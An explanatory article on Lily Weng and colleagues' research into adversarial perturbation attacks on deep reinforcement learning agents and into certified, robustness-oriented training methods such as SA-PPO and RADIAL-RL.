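# Lily Weng's work on the adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents

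## How can small changes to its inputs make a trained agent fail?

Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, an assistant professor at UC San Diego, studies how small, deliberate changes to their inputs make neural networks fail, and how to make the networks withstand them. Her MIT doctoral thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (2020), developed ways to estimate, and in some cases prove, how much change a network can tolerate. According to her UC San Diego profile page, *Lily Weng*, she aims to make AI systems "more robust, reliable, explainable, trustworthy and safer".

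Since 2019, part of Weng's work has dealt with agents, systems that act repeatedly in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game or moves a robot's joints. The earliest of these papers is Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) attacked agents that control simulated bodies, using a network that predicts where each action will lead.

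Weng is last author on the later papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL-RL, a way of training agents to resist altered inputs. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2020 attack to teams of cooperating agents. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) introduced two agents, S-DQN and S-PPO, that are trained to choose each action by combining the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. The main rival to RADIAL-RL came from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Weng was not an author of that paper, but four of its seven authors had worked with her on robustness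 in 2018.

### How an agent chooses its actions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores that step, and the environment moves to a new state. This repeats until the end of the episode, which might be one game or one run of a robot. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over an episode.

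Where the agent picks from a short list of actions, like the joystick positions of an Atari console, a common method is the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes in a state *s* and puts out one number for every possible action *a*. This Q-value, Q(*s*, *a*), estimates the total reward still to come if the agent takes *a* now and the best available actions afterwards. The agent simply takes the action with the largest Q-value. During training, the algorithm moves Q(*s*, *a*) towards

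*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward that arrived, *s*′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ open to the agent there, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1.

Researchers often use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train agents that control a robot's motors, where each command is an amount. A PPO network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each motor command, and the agent samples the command from the bell curve they define. Training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected, and a clipping rule discourages any single update from changing the policy too much.

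If a DQN's two best Q-values are close together, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order and make the agent press left instead of right. A PPO agent's command shifts gradually, and the damage depends on the size of the shift.

### What the attacker may change

In most of the attacks on trained agents in Weng's papers, the attacker changes only what the agent observes, and in all of them the network's weights stay the same. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the environment is in state *s*, but the attacker shows the agent ν(*s*). The agent acts on ν(*s*), and the environment moves on from the true *s*. They give the example of a car that reads its position from GPS. Given a wrong coordinate, the car plans a route that would be safe from that position and drives into a wall. Some of Weng's papers let the attacker change more than the observations. In the work of Wang and colleagues,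 the perturbation can act on the true state of the system as well as on the readings.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and a budget, written ε, limits that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The Atari agents in the RADIAL paper work from images of 84 by 84 pixels (7,056 pixels), with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A person would see no difference if every pixel changed by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. That perturbation measures about 0.004 in the ℓ∞ norm and about 0.33 in the ℓ2 norm.

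A white-box attacker has the network, including its weights, and can calculate how each input affects each output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must use other methods, such as watching how the outputs respond. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried both kinds of attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* and reported a significant drop in performance whatever the task or training algorithm. Pham and colleagues credit them with the first demonstration that deep reinforcement learning agents are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

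The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which researchers usually trace to Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Against a DQN with an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Take the true image and add a small random perturbation within the budget.
2. Pick a loss, a number that rises as the agent's preferred action loses ground to the others.
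3. Use the network's weights to compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its true value back to the limit. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, typically between ten and a few hundred times.

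In symbols, with *x* for the true image and *L* for the loss, one round is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ)), *x* − ε, *x* + ε).

The name speaks of descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

### From a perfect score to the worst one

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the final margin ranges from −21 to +21. Oikarinen and colleagues took a standard DQN that scored +21 without interference and used a ten-step PGD attack to shift each pixel by up to 1/255 on every frame. Under attack, its score over 20 games was −21.

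Researchers in the field report two figures. The clean reward is the total an agent earns when nobody attacks it. The reward under attack is the total it earns while a specified attack alters its observations within a stated limit.

In the same paper, an ordinary agent trained with A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing actions by Q-values, kept its +21 score in Pong under the same budget. This result fits poorly with the broad finding of 2017. It doesn't guarantee that A3C would hold up at budgets larger than 1/255 or in harder games, but it does mean that much of the collapse in Pong comes from how the DQN learned, and that one agent's score should not be taken to represent all agents.

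An agent's action helps determine what it observes next, so a mistake carries forward, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one picture starts afresh on the next. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that one changed action early in an episode can change everything that follows. Other changed actions do no harm, such as a paddle twitching while the ball is at the far end of the screen. The number of frames on which an attack changes the action is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does, which is why researchers look at whole games. Some attackers exploit the difference between frames by attacking only at chosen moments, a tactic that Lin and colleagues tried on Atari agents in 2017.

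The feedback can be worse for a machine with mass and momentum. Wang and colleagues considered a perturbation that continues at every time step, indefinitely, and warned that small input errors can change the control actions enough to destabilize the system or push it into an unsafe state.

### Proving that no attack will work

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, ran a PGD attack for 200 steps, with ten random restarts, on an image of a handwritten eight. The network still classified the result as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limit on perturbation size then found a perturbed image that the network classified as a two.

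Before she worked on agents, Weng researched ways to compute bounds on a network's outputs rather than search for inputs that make it fail. These bounds are lower and upper limits that the outputs cannot cross under any perturbation within the budget. Suppose the Q-value of "up" must lie between 0.7 and 1.3, and the Q-value of every other action must be below 0.6. Then no attack within the budget can stop the agent from choosing "up" in that state.

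The way to get such limits with the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, a single unit might compute ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If both inputs are 1 and the budget is 0.1, each input can range from 0.9 to 1.1.

At the midpoint the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. An error of 0.1 in *x*₁ moves the sum by 0.2, while the same error in *x*₂ moves it by 0.1. In the worst case both errors move the sum in the same direction, by a total of 0.3, so it lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Both ends are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the unit's output has the same interval. The next layer takes that interval as its input, and so on to the end of the network. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

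However, the intervals IBP computes can be wider than necessary. Suppose the next layer subtracts a second unit, ReLU(*x*₁), whose interval is 0.9 to 1.1, from the first. IBP combines the extremes and gets −0.4 to 0.4. But *x*₁ cannot be low for one unit and high for the other at the same time. The difference is actually *x*₁ − *x*₂, which stays between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers, the excess width accumulates until the intervals of competing actions overlap, and they can no longer be used to determine whether an attack exists.

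Two methods that Weng helped to create in 2018 avoid much of this slack. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), on which she was joint first author, introduced one of them, Fast-Lin. It uses linear formulas, rather than intervals alone, to track how each output depends on the original inputs. When a ReLU unit is certain to be on, the formula is exact, and the small example above gives the true range of −0.2 to 0.2. When the unit could be on or off, Fast-Lin bounds its output between two parallel lines.

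Finding the exact limit of a network's robustness is NP-complete, and in practice it took hours for a network of 300 units. Fast-Lin instead computes a guaranteed underestimate of that limit, which took tens of seconds on one processor core for networks of more than 10,000 units. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced its successor, CROWN. CROWN lets the two lines that bound each unit's output have different slopes, which improved the guarantees by up to 26 per cent, and it also works on networks with units other than ReLU.

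All of this work concerned classifiers, which handle each input separately. In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues combined bounds on a policy's output with control theory to show that a system in a feedback loop would stay within safe limits indefinitely. On the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they certified robustness five times better than a traditional method. RADIAL-RL later used output bounds during the agent's training.

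### Attackers, faulty sensors and the case for acting early

Sensor readings can be wrong even without an attacker, because GPS drifts and cameras pick up noise. Zhang and colleagues describe their adversary as the worst case of measurement error for this reason. An agent that is robust to every perturbation up to a given size is also robust to any sensor fault of that size.

An agent that works well with an ordinary noisy camera may still collapse under PGD, because random errors mostly cancel while an attacker's errors add up. Consider an output that adds up all 7,056 pixel values. If each pixel shifts by ε up or down at random, the output typically moves by about 84ε. If an attacker shifts every pixel in the same direction, it moves by 7,056ε, which is 84 times as far. Tests with random noise can therefore miss the weakness. Wang and colleagues used a deliberate attack to find failures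 that exhaustive random simulation had not revealed. Sun and colleagues note that PPO agents tolerate random noise better than DQN agents do.

Weng and her colleagues argue from these failures that agents must be made robust before they are deployed. The Fast-Lin paper lists security cameras, self-driving cars and aircraft control as uses under threat. Oikarinen and colleagues mention self-driving and robotics, and Pham and colleagues add robot swarms, electricity distribution and traffic control. In 2024 Sun and colleagues called it "imperative" to strengthen agents before real-world use, especially in safety-critical tasks. Weng told UC San Diego that in autonomous driving, more robust and interpretable AI would mean "safer navigation systems, reducing accidents caused by AI errors".

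The argument is strongest when a single failure could kill someone and random testing would not have exposed the fault. It is weaker as a prediction of what real attackers will do. The attack on Pong used the DQN's weights and could change every pixel of every frame, and someone at the roadside could do neither. Attackers do not always need access to the computer, though, because researchers have fooled image classifiers by altering physical objects.

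## How did Weng and her co-authors look for failures in continuous control?

In continuous control, where an agent's commands are amounts, the harm from an altered reading depends on where the body goes next. Weng and her colleagues noted that most attacks on trained agents before 2020 targeted discrete actions and were model-free, meaning the attacker did not try to predict how the environment would respond. In their own attack, the attacker first learns to predict that response.

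### Predicting where a command leads

Pham and colleagues, who later extended the attack to teams, write out both of its steps as mathematics. In the first, the attacker records transitions. Each one consists of a state *s*ₜ, the action *a*ₜ that the agent took there and the state *s*ₜ₊₁ that followed. The attacker then trains a network *f* to predict the next state from the other two, by adjusting its weights φ to minimise

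Σ ‖*f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; φ) − *s*ₜ₊₁‖²,

the squared error summed over all the recorded transitions. This network is the learned dynamics model.

The second step takes place while the agent is running. The attacker has already chosen a failure state *g*, such as a walking robot lying on the ground. At every time step the attacker looks for the change Δ*s* to the agent's observation that brings the predicted next state as close as possible to *g*. For a single agent, the problem is to

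minimise *d*(*ŝ*ₜ₊₁, *g*) over Δ*s*,

where *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ + Δ*s*) and ‖Δ*s*‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here π is the agent's policy, *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state, *d* measures the distance between two states, and ε is the budget in the chosen norm *p*. Every altered reading must also stay within the range that the state can take. The dynamics model receives the true state, since only the agent receives the altered reading. The policy and the dynamics model are neural networks, so the attacker can calculate how each reading affects the predicted distance and use PGD to reduce that distance.

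Suppose a drone hovers at one metre, and its policy corrects half of any error it reads in its height. A false reading of 1.1 metres makes it descend by 5 centimetres, and a false reading of 0.9 metres makes it climb by 5 centimetres. An attacker who only tries to change the command as much as possible has no reason to prefer either reading. An attacker who has a dynamics model and a failure state on the ground picks 1.1 metres, because that reading moves the drone towards the ground.

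One step is a short horizon, since a stumble can take several steps to become a fall. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a form of the 2020 attack that predicts three steps ahead. It passes each predicted state back to the policy and the resulting action back to the dynamics model, and chooses the first perturbation for its effect on the last state. They pushed that state as far as possible from the one the undisturbed agent would have reached, but remarked that steering towards a failure would be more reasonable. The drawback of predicting further ahead is that the model's errors build up along with the effects of the perturbation.

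Oikarinen and colleagues also cite the 2020 paper, along with two others, for perturbations of both observations and actions. To alter an action, the attacker adds a perturbation after the policy has chosen it. The forecast works as before.

Weng and her colleagues tested their attack in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on agents controlling a fish, a walker, a humanoid and a cart that balances a pole. They found it much more effective and efficient than model-free attacks, both at lowering the agents' reward and at driving them into unsafe states.

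Reward and safety are worth measuring separately, because an agent can keep most of its reward while it becomes dangerous. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked agents trained to respect safety limits. In a driving simulator, their strongest attack lowered the average reward by only 4 per cent, from 256.5 to 246.7, but raised the average number of time steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to almost 12 per episode.

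### Attacking a team

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents with separate policies share one reward. Pham and colleagues' attack, c-MBA, perturbs only some agents' observations to lower the whole team's reward. In most of their tests, several agents each controlled some of the joints of a single MuJoCo body. In the ant, for example, a separate agent controls the two joints of each of the four legs. c-MBA's dynamics model takes the states and actions of all the agents together, and the perturbation budget applies to each attacked agent separately.

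To choose a failure state by hand, the attacker has to know what each number in the state means. Pham and colleagues set the walker's height to zero, because the episode ends when the walker falls. For the ant, they set the horizontal speed to zero. They also tried an automatic method, which takes the state that followed the recorded transition with the lowest reward. This method needs no extra data, and on the MuJoCo bodies it worked at least as well as the hand-picked states. Some of the recordings came from agents acting at random, so they probably included many bad outcomes.

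Pham and colleagues compared c-MBA with random noise and with an attack they adapted from 2020 work by Jieyu Lin and colleagues. The adapted attack trains a hostile policy for one agent over a million time steps, then perturbs the real agent's observations to make it act as the hostile policy would. When one leg of the ant was attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, c-MBA reduced team reward on average by 1.7 times as much as the adapted attack, six times as much as Gaussian noise and nine times as much as uniform noise. In one run it flipped the ant over after 440 time steps, which the other attacks failed to do. The advantage was smaller in a simulation of moving particles, where c-MBA did only slightly better than noise against two agents and clearly better only against three.

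An attacker who can reach only a few of the agents has to choose which ones to attack. Finding the exact best choice requires a yes-or-no variable for every agent, which makes the problem much harder to solve. c-MBA instead uses a second network to give each agent a weight between 0 and 1. PGD adjusts this network and the perturbation together, and the attacker targets the agents with the largest weights. On a cheetah with six agents, one for each joint, this method took away 33 per cent more reward than attacking a fixed choice of agents and 80 per cent more than attacking randomly chosen ones.

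It also beat a greedy search by 35 per cent. At each time step, the greedy search tried every possible group of agents and kept the one whose predicted next state was closest to failure. The greedy search usually did worse than attacking the best fixed group throughout. This is awkward for the method as a whole, because the greedy search minimises the same distance as c-MBA. The result suggests that closeness to the failure state one step ahead is only a rough guide to how much reward the team will lose.

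The dynamics model can be rough as well. Pham and colleagues trained three of them for the ant and measured their mean squared error on 100,000 test transitions:

| Training data | Passes through the data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.24 |
| 0.2 million transitions | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 million transitions | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 million transitions | 100 | 0.33 |

The attacks worked about equally well with all three trained models. This is probably because the attacker mainly needs to know in which direction to push each reading, and a model can give the right direction even when its prediction of how far the body will move is wrong. The comparison covered only one leg of one body and one-step forecasts, so the result may not hold for attacks that use longer forecasts.

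### Attacks without the network's weights

c-MBA calculates gradients through the agents' own policies, so its attacker must have their weights. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, removed that requirement for agents that see only images. Their attacker can show the agent an altered image and watch its action and the reward that follows.

SEBA trains several networks. A shadow critic learns to estimate the total future reward the agent will earn when given altered images. A generator produces the alterations and learns to lower that estimate. A discriminator learns to tell altered images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are harder to notice. Unlike the one in c-MBA, the dynamics model supplies simulated experience for training the other networks, with four simulated steps for every real one.

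Huang, Jin and colleagues tested SEBA on five MuJoCo tasks and let every attack change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table gives the agents' average reward. PGD had access to the agent's weights, while SimBA and Square, two older attacks on image classifiers, did not.

| Task | No attack | PGD | SimBA | Square | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 52 | 183 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 69 | 752 | 36 |
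| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 33 | 258 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 2.7 | 871 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 652 | 1.3 |

SEBA did more damage than PGD with less access to the agent, probably because its critic estimates reward over the rest of the episode, while PGD works on one image at a time. Greater access still helped in Atari games. PA-AD, a white-box attack that also targets long-run reward, outperformed SEBA in all three games that Huang, Jin and colleagues tried. In Pong, PA-AD reduced the agent's reward from 21 to −21, while SEBA reduced it to 3.

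When Huang, Jin and colleagues removed the dynamics model from SEBA, the attack did about as much damage but needed 800,000 steps in the real environment instead of 160,000. With or without the dynamics model, the attacker had to query the agent 800,000 times during training. Once trained, SEBA's generator needs no further queries, whereas SimBA makes 400 at every time step.

The attacker in Fan and colleagues' work has recordings of 20 safe episodes and a copy of the task environment to practise in, and does not query the agent before the attack. The attacker uses these to train a stand-in for the agent's policy, a dynamics model, and a score that rises as a state looks less like safe behaviour. As in c-MBA, the attack then passes the altered reading through the stand-in policy and the dynamics model to predict a state.

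In a simulated task where a car must stay inside a boundary, the method raised the average number of violations in a 300-step episode from about 1 to 125. Recordings of a different agent on the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target. But the method failed to beat random noise in 3 of the 15 combinations of task and budget.

### What a failed attack leaves open

The dynamics model is used only to choose a perturbation, and the simulator then computes its effects. An attack that succeeds in the simulator therefore shows a weakness in the agent, even if the model predicts poorly. Poor predictions can, however, cause the search to miss failures.

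A tester learns much less from a failed attack. Square left the Reacher agent's reward unchanged at 871. A tester who had tried only Square might have called the agent robust, but SEBA cut its reward to 0.3 with the same budget. Similarly, Oikarinen and colleagues point to 13 defences for neural networks, all published at prestigious conferences, that other researchers broke with more advanced attacks.

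The smallest budget at which any attack succeeds is an upper limit on what the agent can withstand in that setting. A lower limit requires a proof, such as the certificate Wang and colleagues computed for the pole-balancing task. c-MBA does not provide such a proof. When the gap between the two limits is wide, a tester cannot tell whether the agent is fragile or the proven limit is too loose.

### How realistic is the attacker?

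c-MBA's attacker needs the policies' weights, the true state at every time step and the power to rewrite readings before the agents receive them. To choose its victims afresh at each step, it also needs the states of all the agents. SEBA does without the weights, and Fan and colleagues do without the queries, but in both cases the attacker still edits the observation directly.

Other researchers have dropped that assumption. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues made the adversary an opponent in the same simulated world. AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that such an opponent can change what the victim sees only by moving its own body, which was still enough to exploit policies for humanoid robots. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats changes in the environment's dynamics as the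 more realistic risk, since they require no electronic tampering with sensors or controllers.

Jonathan Uesato, one of Weng's co-authors on the 2020 attack, had already expressed a similar reservation. Gleave and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Uesato and others for the view that small perturbations within a norm are only a convenient local approximation of the true worst case.

These objections matter less when the attacker is the agent's own developer, who has the weights and the simulator and wants to find faults before release. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends white-box attacks for this purpose. A tester with full access is less likely to overlook a failure. However, full access does not broaden the kind of failure the test looks for, so an agent that withstands every small change to its readings may still lose to an opponent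 who moves in an unfamiliar way.

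## How can an agent be trained to resist altered inputs?

Zhang and colleagues tried to make agents resistant by attacking them during training, so that they learned from altered readings. This worked badly, although it often works for image classifiers. Ordinary PPO agents trained to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earned a reward of about 3,168 per episode. An agent attacked on half of its training steps earned only 174, even when nobody attacked it after training. A DQN trained on Pong in this way scored 10 without interference and still lost 21–0 under attack. An agent gathers its own training data, so one that keeps failing early on probably sees too few good states to learn from.

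Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen, Chaowei Xiao, Bo Li, Mingyan Liu, Duane Boning and Cho-Jui Hsieh instead proposed SA-PPO and SA-DQN, which leave the training data unchanged and add a penalty to the loss. RADIAL-RL, from Weng's group, does the same. Weng did not work on SA-PPO or SA-DQN, but Zhang, Chen, Boning and Hsieh had written the Fast-Lin paper with her and colleagues, and both lines of work rely on output bounds.

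### The state-adversarial MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving between states, and the discount factor γ. Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) adds *B*(*s*), the set of observations that an attacker may show the agent when the true state is *s*. In their experiments, *B*(*s*) contains every observation within ε of the true one in the ℓ∞ norm. They assume that the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

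For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. Finding the best policy is harder, as Zhang and colleagues show with a task with three states and two actions. In state 1 the agent earns a point for action 2, and in states 2 and 3 it earns a point for action 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always acts correctly collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

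If the attacker may show any state in place of any other, it can make the perfect agent choose wrongly every time, which reduces its total to 0. An agent that ignores what it sees and flips a coin gets 50, with or without an attacker. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 100 if it starts in state 2 or 3, but nothing if it starts in state 1. Under this attack, no policy does at least as well as all the others from every starting state, so the task has no optimal policy in the usual sense.

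Zhang and colleagues therefore set a more modest aim, which is to limit how much an attacker can take away. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* without an attacker, and Ṽ(*s*) the total under the worst attacker. They prove that, for every state,

*V*(*s*) − Ṽ(*s*) ≤ α · max *D*(π(·|*s*), π(·|*ŝ*)),

where the maximum runs over all states *s* and all readings *ŝ* in *B*(*s*). *D* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 when the false reading doesn't affect the agent's behaviour and 1 when the two readings lead to entirely different actions.

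The constant α in the proof was 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected this to 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises α from 19,802 to 20,000, which hardly matters in practice. The size of α matters more. The discounted total of such rewards is always between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200, and the theorem gives a useful limit only if *D* is below 0.01. The theorem is a reason to keep an agent's behaviour steady under perturbation, but it can't be used to predict how much reward an agent will lose in an attack.

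### Penalising any change of action

SA-PPO turns the theorem into a training method. Total variation is awkward to compute for the bell curves from which a PPO agent samples its commands, so Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure that puts a ceiling on it. If the standard deviation σ does not depend on the state, the penalty for one motor command in state *s* is

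max (μ(*ŝ*) − μ(*s*))² / 2σ²,

where μ is the mean command and the maximum runs over the readings *ŝ* in *B*(*s*). If σ is 0.2 and the worst reading shifts the mean by 0.1, the penalty is 0.125. The algorithm adds up the penalties over the states the agent visits, multiplies the sum by a weight and adds it to the ordinary PPO loss.

The worst reading is hard to find because the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the true reading, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. One version of SA-PPO adds random noise to the search so that it can leave that point. The other, which Zhang and colleagues label "convex", uses output bounds to compute an upper limit on the penalty, and training reduces that limit instead. In both versions, the budget grows from zero to its full size over the first three-quarters of training.

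For a DQN, total variation is 0 if the best action stays the same and 1 if it changes. A jump like that gives training nothing to follow, so SA-DQN measures how close a rival action can come. If *a*\* is the action with the largest Q-value at the true state, the penalty is

max{ max [*Q*(*ŝ*, *a*) − *Q*(*ŝ*, *a*\*)], −*c* },

where the inner maximum runs over the allowed readings *ŝ* and the rival actions *a*. The penalty keeps falling until *a*\* leads every rival by the margin *c* under every allowed perturbation.

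The same reasoning gives the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which searches for the reading that moves the agent's mean command furthest from its original value. The attack needs the policy's weights but no estimate of future reward, and it does not check whether the new command is worse than the original. The attacker without a dynamics model in the earlier drone example used this attack.

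The table gives Zhang and colleagues' average rewards over 50 episodes and uses the "convex" versions of their agents. They attacked the three simulated robots with MAD and the Atari agents with ten-step PGD.

| Task (budget) | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | SA, clean | SA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,168 | 1,505 | 3,704 | 3,443 |
| Walker2D (0.05) | 4,620 | 4,469 | 4,487 | 4,343 |
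| Humanoid (0.075) | 5,271 | 1,140 | 6,401 | 6,380 |
| Pong (1/255) | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway (1/255) | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist (1/255) | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

The penalty lowered reward on unaltered inputs somewhat in Freeway but raised it in Humanoid. The Humanoid gain is unlikely to be luck, because Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents of each kind and saw it consistently.

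MAD is a favourable test for SA-PPO, though, because the attack maximises exactly what the training minimises, as a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues pointed out. Another attack in the same paper, which first learns to estimate the agent's future reward, cut the SA-PPO agent's score on Hopper to 1,236.

A second reviewer asked what happens when a good policy has to change sharply between neighbouring states, as when a car reaches the point where it must brake. The penalty would then discourage good driving. Some of this conflict is unavoidable. If the attacker can make two states look identical, no policy can act correctly in both. But the penalty is also the same whether a changed action is disastrous or harmless, and a different penalty could avoid that.

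### RADIAL: penalising the changes that cost most

RADIAL-RL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, trains the network on a mixture of two losses:

*L* = κ · *L*_nom + (1 − κ) · *L*_adv.

*L*_nom is the ordinary loss of the underlying algorithm, and *L*_adv measures how badly the network could perform under perturbation. κ lies between 0 and 1, and at κ = 1 the method is ordinary training. RADIAL computes *L*_adv using interval bound propagation (IBP), the way to get output bounds that requires the least computation.

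For a DQN, *L*_adv is a penalty on overlap between the bounds of different actions. Take a state in which the agent chose action *a*, and let *d* be the amount by which *Q*(*a*) exceeds the Q-value of a rival *y*, or zero if it doesn't. The penalty for that rival is

*d* · max(0, upper bound of *Q*(*y*) − lower bound of *Q*(*a*) + ½*d*),

and the algorithm adds up the penalties for all the rivals. The term ½*d* is a safety margin.

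Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 5, with bounds of 4.2 and 5.8, and there are two rivals:

| | Rival with Q = 3 | Rival with Q = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Difference *d* | 2 | 0.1 |
| Margin ½*d* | 1 | 0.05 |
| Overlap, including margin | 3.9 − 4.2 + 1 = 0.7 | 5.6 − 4.2 + 0.05 = 1.45 |
| Penalty | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.1 × 1.45 = 0.145 |

RADIAL penalizes the rival action valued at 3 almost ten times as heavily as the one valued at 4.9, even though an attacker might be able to cause a switch only to the latter. The bounds already rule out a switch to the action at 3, because its upper bound of 3.9 is below the preferred action's lower bound of 4.2. Its penalty is larger because switching from 5 to 3 would lose two points of expected reward, while switching from 5 to 4.9 would lose a tenth of a point. Most of the penalty therefore serves to keep the much worse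 action's bounds well below those of the preferred action.

SA-DQN's margin *c* is 1 whatever the actions are worth. With the same bounds, the rival at 3 would stay at least 0.3 behind the chosen action, while the rival at 4.9 could lead it by 1.4. SA-DQN's penalty depends only on the rival with the largest possible lead, so here it is 1.4 and comes entirely from the action at 4.9. The penalty would keep falling until the chosen action led by 1, whereas RADIAL's margin for the same pair is 0.05. Because the two actions are worth almost the same, the network can reach a lead of 1 only by getting at least one of their Q-values wrong, which works against the ordinary DQN loss.

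For A3C, which has no Q-values, RADIAL applies an overlap penalty to the outputs that determine the probability of each action. This approach does not work when actions are continuous quantities, such as a robot's motor commands. The policy outputs only a mean and a standard deviation for a command, rather than a separate output for each possible command. Commands close to the mean are nearly as probable as the mean itself and usually nearly as good, so there is no gap between actions to protect.

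For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues instead compute an upper limit on the ordinary loss under any allowed perturbation. PPO scores each recorded action by its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. The loss is highest when a perturbation makes actions with a positive advantage as unlikely as possible and actions with a negative advantage as likely as possible, so RADIAL computes the loss using those probabilities.

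For example, suppose the agent issued a command of 0.5 when its mean was 0.4 and σ was 0.2, and IBP bounds the perturbed mean between 0.3 and 0.6. If the command had an advantage of +2, the worst mean is 0.3, the furthest from 0.5. The command's probability density falls to 0.69 times its original value, and its contribution to the loss rises from −2 to −1.37. If the advantage was −2, the worst mean is 0.5, which makes the bad command 1.13 times as likely and raises the loss from 2 to 2.27. A perturbation that makes good commands more likely adds nothing to RADIAL's loss, whereas SA-PPO penalises a shift of the mean in either direction.

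### How the agents scored

Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL on Atari games, MuJoCo robots and ProcGen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. They report that their agents consistently outperformed earlier methods. The clearest case is the Atari game RoadRunner, where RADIAL-DQN scored 39,560 and SA-DQN 20,170 under PGD attacks of up to 3/255 per pixel. Zhang and colleagues had designed SA-DQN for attacks of up to 1/255, and their own RoadRunner agent scored 44,732 under attacks of that size. Some of the gap may therefore come from testing SA-DQN against stronger attacks than it was designed for.

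The MuJoCo results are less one-sided. On Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner, SA-PPO beat RADIAL-PPO at a budget of 0.15. On Hopper, RADIAL-PPO earned 3,252 under a MAD attack with a budget of 0.075, below the 3,443 that Zhang and colleagues had published for SA-PPO. That difference is small compared with the variation between episodes, as the SA-PPO score has a standard deviation of 467. But RADIAL's advantage on Hopper still depends on which SA-PPO agent it is compared with.

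Walker2D, a two-legged walking task, is a poor test for comparing defences against the MAD attack, because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent lost only 3 per cent of its reward to that attack at a budget of 0.05. A high score for RADIAL or SA-PPO under the same attack is therefore weak evidence that the training had any effect.

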